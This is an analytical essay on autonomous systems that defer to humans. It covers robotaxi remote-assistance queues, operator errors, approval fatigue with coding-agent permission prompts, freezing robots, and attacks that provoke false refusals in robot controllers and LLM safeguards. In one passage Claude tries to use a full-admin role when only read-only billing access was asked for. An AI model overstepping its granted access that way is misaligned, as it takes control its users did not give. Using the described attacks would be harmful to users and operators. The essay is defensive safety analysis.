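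At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars. However, its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. How much work each car creates is unknown. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often people help their vehicles, and none would disclose it.

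Waymo's service kept growing, and in August 2026 it won approval to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter two new markets (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Mass stoppages also continued. Dozens of cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In both cases a single cause stopped several cars at once, whether or not slow remote help played a part. California ordered Waymo off its freeways that same week, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways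 due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction zones, which are a separate problem.

### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose 200 cars each make 3 requests an hour, and each request takes one minute of an operator's time. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 operators constantly busy. Four operators can answer only 240 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 360 an hour.

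Even 10 operators are too few, because they have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. The standard Erlang formula for call centres gives an average wait of 41 seconds with 11 operators, 13 seconds with 12 and less than 3 seconds with 14. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around one minute.

If a waiting car makes no further requests, the backlog won't keep growing by 360 an hour. With four operators, it levels off when only 80 cars are moving, because those cars make the 240 requests an hour that the operators can answer. The other 120 cars, most of the fleet, are stopped and blocking the road, each for about 30 minutes at a time.

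A manager who staffs for the average load could easily choose four operators, which is too few for a blackout. Suppose the 200 cars normally make 60 requests an hour in total, enough work for one operator, and a blackout raises this to 600 for one hour. The average over the day is still only 82.5 requests an hour, about a third of what four operators can handle. But with four operators, about 114 cars are standing still by the end of that hour, and clearing the queue takes another 35 minutes even if the signals come back on at once.

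The average is misleading because the requests share a cause. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute. If the requests are independent, about 10 cars send one in a typical minute, and more than 20 do so in about 0.2% of minutes. If a shared cause makes all the cars request help together, all 1,000 do so in 1% of minutes and none do in the rest. The average is 10 per minute in both cases, but 20 operators, almost always enough for independent requests, are far too few when every car needs help at once. As the fleet grows, the number of independent requests varies less relative to its average, but a spike from a shared cause grows with the fleet.

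For the same reason, a help rate measured on separate tasks, like KnowNo's, doesn't show how many operators a fleet needs. A designer also has to estimate how many robots could request help at once, by replaying a blackout or flood across the whole fleet. Stopped cars can add to a spike in requests by blocking other cars, which may then need help too.

A company could hire enough operators for the worst hour, but most of them would usually have nothing to do. It could also limit the number of cars to what its operators could handle in an emergency. At 3 requests an hour, four operators can support fewer than 80 cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Before the November flood, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its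 fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Some cars still got stuck, so a smaller fleet limits the disruption but doesn't prevent it.

When many requests for help have the same cause, an operator can answer them together. During a blackout, hundreds of cars may request confirmation that they can treat a particular signal as a four-way stop. An operator can resolve most of these requests by confirming once that the whole district has no power, which is roughly how Waymo's new blackout regions work.

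### People give wrong answers

A prompt answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash occurred, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

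The car had been right to stop, so asking for help turned a correct rejection into a false acceptance. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, but Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on such assurances. A car can readily reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in the way, but it is harder for it to reject an answer it requested because its own assessment was uncertain.

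### Approving one step after another

People can also stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, where the programming agent asked for permission before running commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

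Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue may explain the fall, but testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the later figure could partly reflect a different mix of people. The early figure may matter more for design because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not have made them reliable.

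The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 it blocked. The testers and the classifier thus tended to miss the same commands, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than real users, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the classifier's score, because Anthropic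 reported a false rejection rate of 0.4% for an earlier version. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these limitations are unlikely to reverse it, but the exact figures may not apply to engineers working on their own systems.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, though not necessarily out of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Many users also find ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Frequent requests can lead people to switch off the protection, as false alarms might with the F-16's collision avoidance system.

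### Asking about the plan

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and users usually know more about that than about whether a particular shell command is safe. Plans also come up for approval less often, and before the agent has done any work that a rejection would waste.

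This comparison isn't controlled, however. Nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would catch, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their minds. The 39% therefore measures engagement more than the ability to detect danger.

Approving the plan also can't replace checking the steps. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier caught Claude trying to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine, because the problem was visible only in the command.

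A sensible division is for people to judge goals and plans while an automatic verifier checks each step against the approved plan. The system then asks the person only when the verifier can't determine whether to allow a step that goes beyond the plan or can't be undone. The question should state what the step would change, for example, "This role can delete the account. Do you want to grant it?" If the system only asks for approval of a command, the person has to work out its effect, which they may have to do dozens of times a day.

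### Using an answer without adopting it

Methods for learning to defer, including the sequential one of Joshi and colleagues, usually let the expert's decision stand once the system has handed over. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, separate buying an answer from adopting it. Their system has its own prediction $h$ and can pay for an expert's answer $M$. Its final prediction is then

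$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h),$$

where $\Delta$ is a correction that the system has learned from earlier answers and fixes before it sees the new one.

Suppose a system predicts temperatures with an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts are always 3 degrees too high and also have a random squared error of 1, so their total squared error is $3^2 + 1 = 10$. A system that has to use the forecast unchanged should never request it. If the system can subtract the 3 degrees, the error falls to 1, and the forecast is worth requesting when the penalty for asking, in the same units as the squared error, is below 3.

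The system must decide whether to buy while it is still learning the correction. If it has learned to subtract only 1 degree so far, the error is $2^2 + 1 = 5$, which is still larger than the error of its own prediction. A system that judged the expert by these early results would stop buying and never learn the rest of the correction.

Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating how good each expert could be after correction. They prove that the total loss from unfinished corrections grows at most logarithmically with the number of purchases. Their method accounts for this loss when estimating an expert's value, and adds a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain. If the best corrections and their errors follow the method's assumed models, the average gap in cost per decision between the method and a rule that already knows the best correction shrinks towards zero.

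On one synthetic and three weather datasets, the method's total cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected. A simpler rule for choosing experts did equally well on three of the four datasets when given the same corrections, so most of the gain probably came from correcting the answers. On one dataset, the system asked an expert on 96% of decisions, but on only 0.1% when the price of asking was fifty times higher.

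The experts in these tests were computer models and simulated sensors, not people. The system also learned the true outcome whether or not it had asked an expert. When a robot holds back because an operator advised it to, it usually can't learn what would have happened if it had acted, so a company would need replays or audits to measure its operators' errors.

The principle also applies to yes-or-no answers. Suppose a car is 90% sure that it is facing a school bus with active signals, and operators answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the operator answers "No", Bayes' rule gives

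$$P(\text{bus} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%.$$

That risk is far too high for driving past a bus with children around it. The car should stay where it is and ask a second person, preferably without showing them the first answer. If the car had been only 10% sure, the same "No" would leave a risk of about 0.6%. The decision therefore has to take into account both the car's confidence and the person's answer, which requires calibrated probabilities for the car and the operators.

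### What to do while no answer comes

A request for help needs a time limit and a default action for when the limit passes. In normal conditions, Waymo's agents answer in seconds on average, and its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. Waymo also says that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over. But a car in a long queue for an agent is still connected, so a rule triggered only by a lost connection would leave it waiting.

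The time limit should depend on the value of the answer. Suppose a confirmation lowers the chance of a mistake at a dark signal by 0.1 percentage points, and a mistake is as bad as blocking the intersection for 3,000 minutes. The confirmation is then worth three minutes of waiting. With 11 operators, the car waits about 101 seconds on average, 41 in the queue and 60 while an operator handles the request, so it should usually ask. With four operators and a half-hour wait, it should treat the signal as a four-way stop and go when the way is clear. A rule that always asks at the same level of uncertainty doesn't account for the length of the wait or the delay that each request causes for everyone behind it in the queue.

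The default when no one answers must still be safe. If a car's confidence is too low for it to cross an intersection unaided, it should pull out of traffic while it still can, preferably before the intersection. For an irreversible action that can wait, such as deleting a database, the system should treat no reply as a refusal.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, judges how autonomous a car is by what it does while it waits. A car at level 4 on the industry's scale should manage failures and stop safely without a person. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

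Smith also suggests that handling the queue poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which operators answered requests mattered. Suppose one operator has 20 requests that take a minute each, and the last comes from a car in front of an ambulance. Moving that request to the front cuts its wait for an answer from 20 minutes to one and adds a minute to each of the others. The total waiting time stays the same, but the ambulance gets through 19 minutes sooner.

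## When declining becomes the failure: freezing, oscillation and provoked refusals

The robotaxis that waited at dark signals in San Francisco were each following a cautious rule, but together they blocked the streets. A rule that declines too readily can fail in three ways: the machine may freeze because it finds no acceptable action, it may switch back and forth without making progress, or someone may trigger its refusals on purpose. A team that counts only accidents will miss most of these failures.

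### The freezing robot problem

Suppose a robot is travelling along a corridor 4 m wide and a person is walking towards it down the middle. The robot predicts the person's position from their current velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. After one second, the 95% range for the person's sideways position is about 1 m either way. After two seconds it is about 2 m either way, which fills the corridor. A robot that plans more than two seconds ahead finds no safe path, although the person will take up only half a metre of the corridor's width.

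Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. The obvious remedy is to predict each person more accurately, and this works in sparse crowds. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that robots can freeze even with perfect predictions. If the planner knows the exact future path $\bar z_i$ of each of $n$ people, the lowest cost it can achieve is

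$$\min_{f_R}\; c(f_R, \bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_n),$$

where $f_R$ is the robot's path and $c$ adds penalties for collisions to the length of the path. The people's paths are fixed, so each extra person can only take away space. In a dense enough crowd, no free path remains, and uncertainty about the people can only make this worse.

The mistake is to treat the people's paths as fixed. Four people walking side by side towards someone in a corridor usually shift a little to let that person through. A prediction that leaves out this response describes what the four would do if the robot weren't there.

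Trautman therefore predicts everyone's paths together, with the robot as one more member of the crowd:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z_i)\, \prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\Big(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\Big).$$

The first product multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths, including the robot's, each taken on its own given the observations $z_i$. The second lowers the probability of any set of paths in which two paths $i$ and $j$ come close at some time $\tau$. The distance between them is $d_{ij}$, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at distance $h$ and 0.99 at distance $3h$.

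Suppose a person's straight path has a weight of 1 and a path slightly to one side has a weight of 0.8. If two people each step aside, the combined weight is 0.64, less a small penalty for closeness. If neither moves and the robot runs into one of them, the combined weight is at most 0.01. The most likely outcome is that both people make room and the robot goes through, so the robot takes the next step of that path. If someone keeps walking straight at it, new observations soon outweigh the expectation that they will yield, and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive.

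*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 completed runs of five navigation methods in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that predicted each person's movement independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best joint model, which performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. The independent planner's caution made it less safe because it chose extreme evasive manoeuvres. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

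Joint prediction can require a lot of computing. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) estimates that simple sampling needs on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples to cover the possible joint movements of $n$ people over $T$ steps. For five people and ten steps, that is about $10^{30}$. His method reduces the number to the order of $2^n$, or 32 for five people.

### Recent evidence from crowds

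Accurate information doesn't prevent freezing. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot among 11 to 21 people in a 3 m by 3 m space. One planner, ORCA, received everyone's true position and velocity. As the crowd grew, it froze more often, and the share of runs in which it reached its goal without a collision fell from 95% to 75%. ORCA already assumes that people share the work of avoiding collisions, so a fixed assumption of cooperation doesn't prevent freezing either. A learned policy froze less than 1% of the time, and its share of collision-free successes fell only from 96% to 86%. However, it reached the goal in nearly all runs, so roughly one run in eight at the highest density included a collision.

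A robot can also avoid freezing by choosing where to go. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts zones where the robot might freeze and steers around them, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that joins groups of people going the same way. The table compares this robot with one that uses the same low-level planner but aims straight for the goal, on 500 test episodes based on recorded pedestrians.

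| Pedestrians | Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time steps frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| React to the robot | Follows groups | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| React to the robot | Straight to goal | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Don't react | Follows groups | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Don't react | Straight to goal | 76% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |

When people didn't react, following groups prevented 15 timeouts per 100 episodes but added 3 collisions. On those figures, following groups is worthwhile only if a collision is less than five times as bad as a timeout. But the increase in collisions could be due to chance, and in a denser synthetic crowd, following groups reduced collisions from 9% to 1%.

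Real people may cooperate less than these models predict. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people at two sites assemble block towers in pairs while a robot crossed the same small workspace. At both sites, the robot changed course to avoid collisions significantly more than the people did. At the site with the smaller robot, people on average moved slightly towards a collision. More accurate predictions of human motion didn't make the team more productive, and a robot that ignored people completely and moved at no more than 0.3 m/s reached its goals fastest.

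A designer can allow for this by using the joint model in the proposer but not in the verifier. The proposer suggests moving towards a gap that will probably open, and the verifier accepts a short stretch only if the robot could still stop if the gap stayed closed. At 0.5 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 12.5 cm to stop, so it can get close enough for people to notice it and make room.

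In the logs, a frozen robot has a speed near zero and repeatedly rejects every candidate path while people nearby keep moving. Counting stationary time alone misses some cases. In the HiCrowd tests with reacting pedestrians, ORCA was stationary for only 1.3% of time steps but ran out of time in 23% of episodes. Its paths averaged 40 m, compared with 19 m for the robot that followed groups, so it was mostly wandering. A team should therefore also record timeouts and path lengths, and compare a sample of episodes with what a remote human driver could do.

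### Switching back and forth

A system can also fail by changing its decision too often. Suppose a fallback takes over whenever a robot's safety margin is below 20 cm, and the robot measures the margin ten times a second with errors of up to 5 cm either way. If the true margin stays at 20 cm, each reading is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. With independent errors, the fallback switches on or off about five times a second. The log would show many takeovers that last only one or two control steps, all at margins near 20 cm.

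The remedy is hysteresis, as in Phan and colleagues' stricter condition for returning control. If the fallback takes over when the margin falls below 20 cm and returns control when it rises above 35 cm, measurement errors alone can't cause a switch back. The drawback is extra time under the fallback. If the fallback widens the margin by 10 cm per second, each takeover lasts about 1.5 seconds.

A minimum dwell time instead keeps the fallback in control for a set period. A two-second dwell time limits takeovers to 30 a minute, but the fallback then keeps control for two seconds even when a false alarm clears at once. The rule should apply only to leaving the fallback. If the proposer also had to keep control for two seconds, a car at 10 m/s would travel 20 m before the fallback could act. Dwell times also help when a system has several fallbacks, because controllers that are stable on their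 own can become unstable when they alternate quickly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* explains that waiting between switches gives disturbances time to die down.

The same paper discusses blending, which replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. The fallback's weight rises as the machine nears the boundary, so the movement is smoother. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the proposer steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. It is also difficult to prove that a blend is safe, and the proof may require the fallback to intervene earlier than it otherwise would.

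### Replanning without progress

Replanning loops are slower and harder to spot. Suppose a delivery robot can pass a crowd on the left or the right. It starts left, but people move into the gap after three seconds and the verifier rejects the rest of the plan. The robot turns back and tries the right, where the same thing happens. Each new plan passes its first check, so a limit on consecutive rejections never stops the robot. The log shows many accepted plans, repeated visits to the same places and hardly any net movement. The hallway robot that kept retreating to its pocket was in a similar loop.

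One remedy is to switch plans only when the current one becomes unsafe or a new one is better by a clear margin. If the two routes take about 30 seconds each and the estimates vary by a second, requiring a saving of three seconds stops most pointless changes. The robot gives up at most three seconds of estimated travel time each time it keeps the slower route. The margin doesn't help when the verifier rejects the current plan, as in the crowd example.

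For that case, the system needs a progress check. It records the shortest remaining travel time so far and requires a shorter one within a set period. If there is none, the system has to do something different, such as ask a person, choose another destination or wait out of the way. For software agents, the measure of progress could be the number of subtasks that a separate check has confirmed.

A progress check has to allow more time than any normal detour takes. In one HiCrowd example, the robot left the direct route to join a stream of people and still arrived first, so a check based on straight-line distance might have interrupted the best plan. If normal detours take up to 20 seconds, a 30-second limit leaves them alone, but a stuck robot wastes 30 seconds before the check detects it.

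### When someone provokes the refusal

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars' safety rules kept them from moving, so the protesters didn't need to make them do anything dangerous. Similarly, an attacker who can't get a verifier to approve an unsafe action may still be able to make it reject safe ones.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether harmless objects, such as boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, could make a car give up a manoeuvre it could safely complete. They examined three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Of the nine flaws they found, seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one planner, a fixed safety buffer around objects outside the lane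 could make the lane appear blocked.

Their method can also find ordinary false rejections. It starts from rules about what should not affect a decision, such as the rule that a stationary object clear of the lane shouldn't stop a car from following the lane. The program then adds and moves such objects in simulation until a decision changes. Because the objects are harmless by construction, the team knows the resulting rejection is false without replaying the rejected action.

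In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made small changes to camera images that caused three learned robot controllers (vision-language-action models) to output a "stop" or "do nothing" command. The attack worked 76% of the time on average, ranging from 60% to 95% across the models, and the same image worked with many different instructions. Random noise of the same size had no effect on two of the models and stopped the third 8% of the time. The attack requires full access to the model's parameters, so these rates don't apply to attackers without that access.

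A verifier that checks for dangerous movements has nothing to reject here, because the proposer has stopped. Wang and colleagues point out that people or monitoring software could mistake the robot's stillness for standby or a finished task. The robot can also stay frozen, because a stationary camera keeps capturing the same altered image. A progress check would catch this if the system used separate evidence to confirm that a task is complete, rather than accepting a stop command as proof.

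Language-model safeguards have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can exploit false positives to block legitimate users, either with adversarial text or by tampering with the safeguard's fine-tuning data. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that attackers can hide the text in a template added to a user's requests, so the safeguard rejects harmless requests and the user doesn't know why. The log would show a sudden rise in rejections among users who share a template or configuration, even though their own requests look normal. Removing the altered text ends the attack, so the safeguard should log which part of the input triggered each refusal. The survey also describes agents that enter infinite loops after training on poisoned data. Retry limits can cut such a loop short, but the task still fails.

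### Operators who misuse abstention

A system's operator can also abuse the system's refusals. Rabanser shows that an operator can make a model report artificially low confidence for chosen cases while its accuracy stays high. A lender, for example, could turn away applicants from one district and blame the model's uncertainty. Coverage would fall for that group, but the refusals would look like ordinary caution.

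Rabanser's proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. If a model is 60% confident in a set of answers, about 60% of them should be right. If 95% are right, its reported confidence is too low. The audit also uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove how the model performed without revealing the model. This prevents the operator from showing the auditor a well-calibrated model and using a different one on customers.

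The audit depends on the reference data. Suppose 1,000 cases have an honest confidence of 60%, and the operator has lowered another 50 to that level from 95%. Accuracy across all 1,050 cases is then 61.7%, which looks like a small calibration error. An auditor would have to examine the targeted group separately, and can't do so if the dataset leaves it out. A calibration test also wouldn't detect an operator who kept the confidence scores honest but set a stricter threshold for one group, so auditors should also check the thresholds and compare coverage across groups.

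### Resisting provoked refusals without accepting more danger

The simplest response to provoked refusals is to make the verifier less strict, but this also lets through more unsafe actions when nobody is attacking. For the robot arm tested by Shan and colleagues, raising the rejection threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 increased the share of trials with a hazard from 8.1% to 12.5%. Suppose the same change reduced the share of attacks that force a stop from 80% to 50%. If a hazardous trial were as bad as a forced stop, the change would be worthwhile only if more than about 15% of trials were attacked ($0.044/0.3$). If a hazardous trial were ten times as bad, the change wouldn't be worthwhile even if every trial were attacked.

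This calculation is probably biased towards the looser threshold, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who finds a stronger trigger could raise the success rate back to 80%, while the extra hazards would remain. Correcting a specific error, where possible, is better than loosening the threshold. If a planner stops mistaking objects outside the lane for obstacles in it, the car makes fewer false rejections without relaxing the check on objects that really are in its way.

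Rate limits help against some attacks. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recommends limiting how many requests each user can make in a given time, which stops one user from overloading a service. A fleet could limit how many help requests one car or location can add to the operators' queue. Each source needs its own limit, since an attacker could use up a shared one and block everyone else. Rate limits would not help against altered templates, because each affected user sends a normal number of requests. A car that reaches its limit may still need help, so it must have a safe default.

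A degraded mode reduces the harm from a refusal because the machine does less instead of stopping entirely. A car that replans every 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 15 m of clear road at 10 m/s, but only 1.4 m at 2 m/s. If it can't identify an object by the roadside, it may still be able to creep past and clear the lane. In terms of Chow's rule, driving slowly reduces both the probability of a collision and the loss $L$ if one occurs, so the car can move without increasing the expected harm.

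An attacker may try to force the system into its degraded mode, so that mode must restrict what the machine can do without relaxing any checks. An attack can then slow a car down, but it can't get a dangerous action accepted. Creeping forward doesn't help if an object covers the sensors, and many irreversible actions have no slower or smaller version. A software agent can't partly delete a database, for example, but it can make a backup or prepare the deletion for someone to approve, and continue with other work while it waits.
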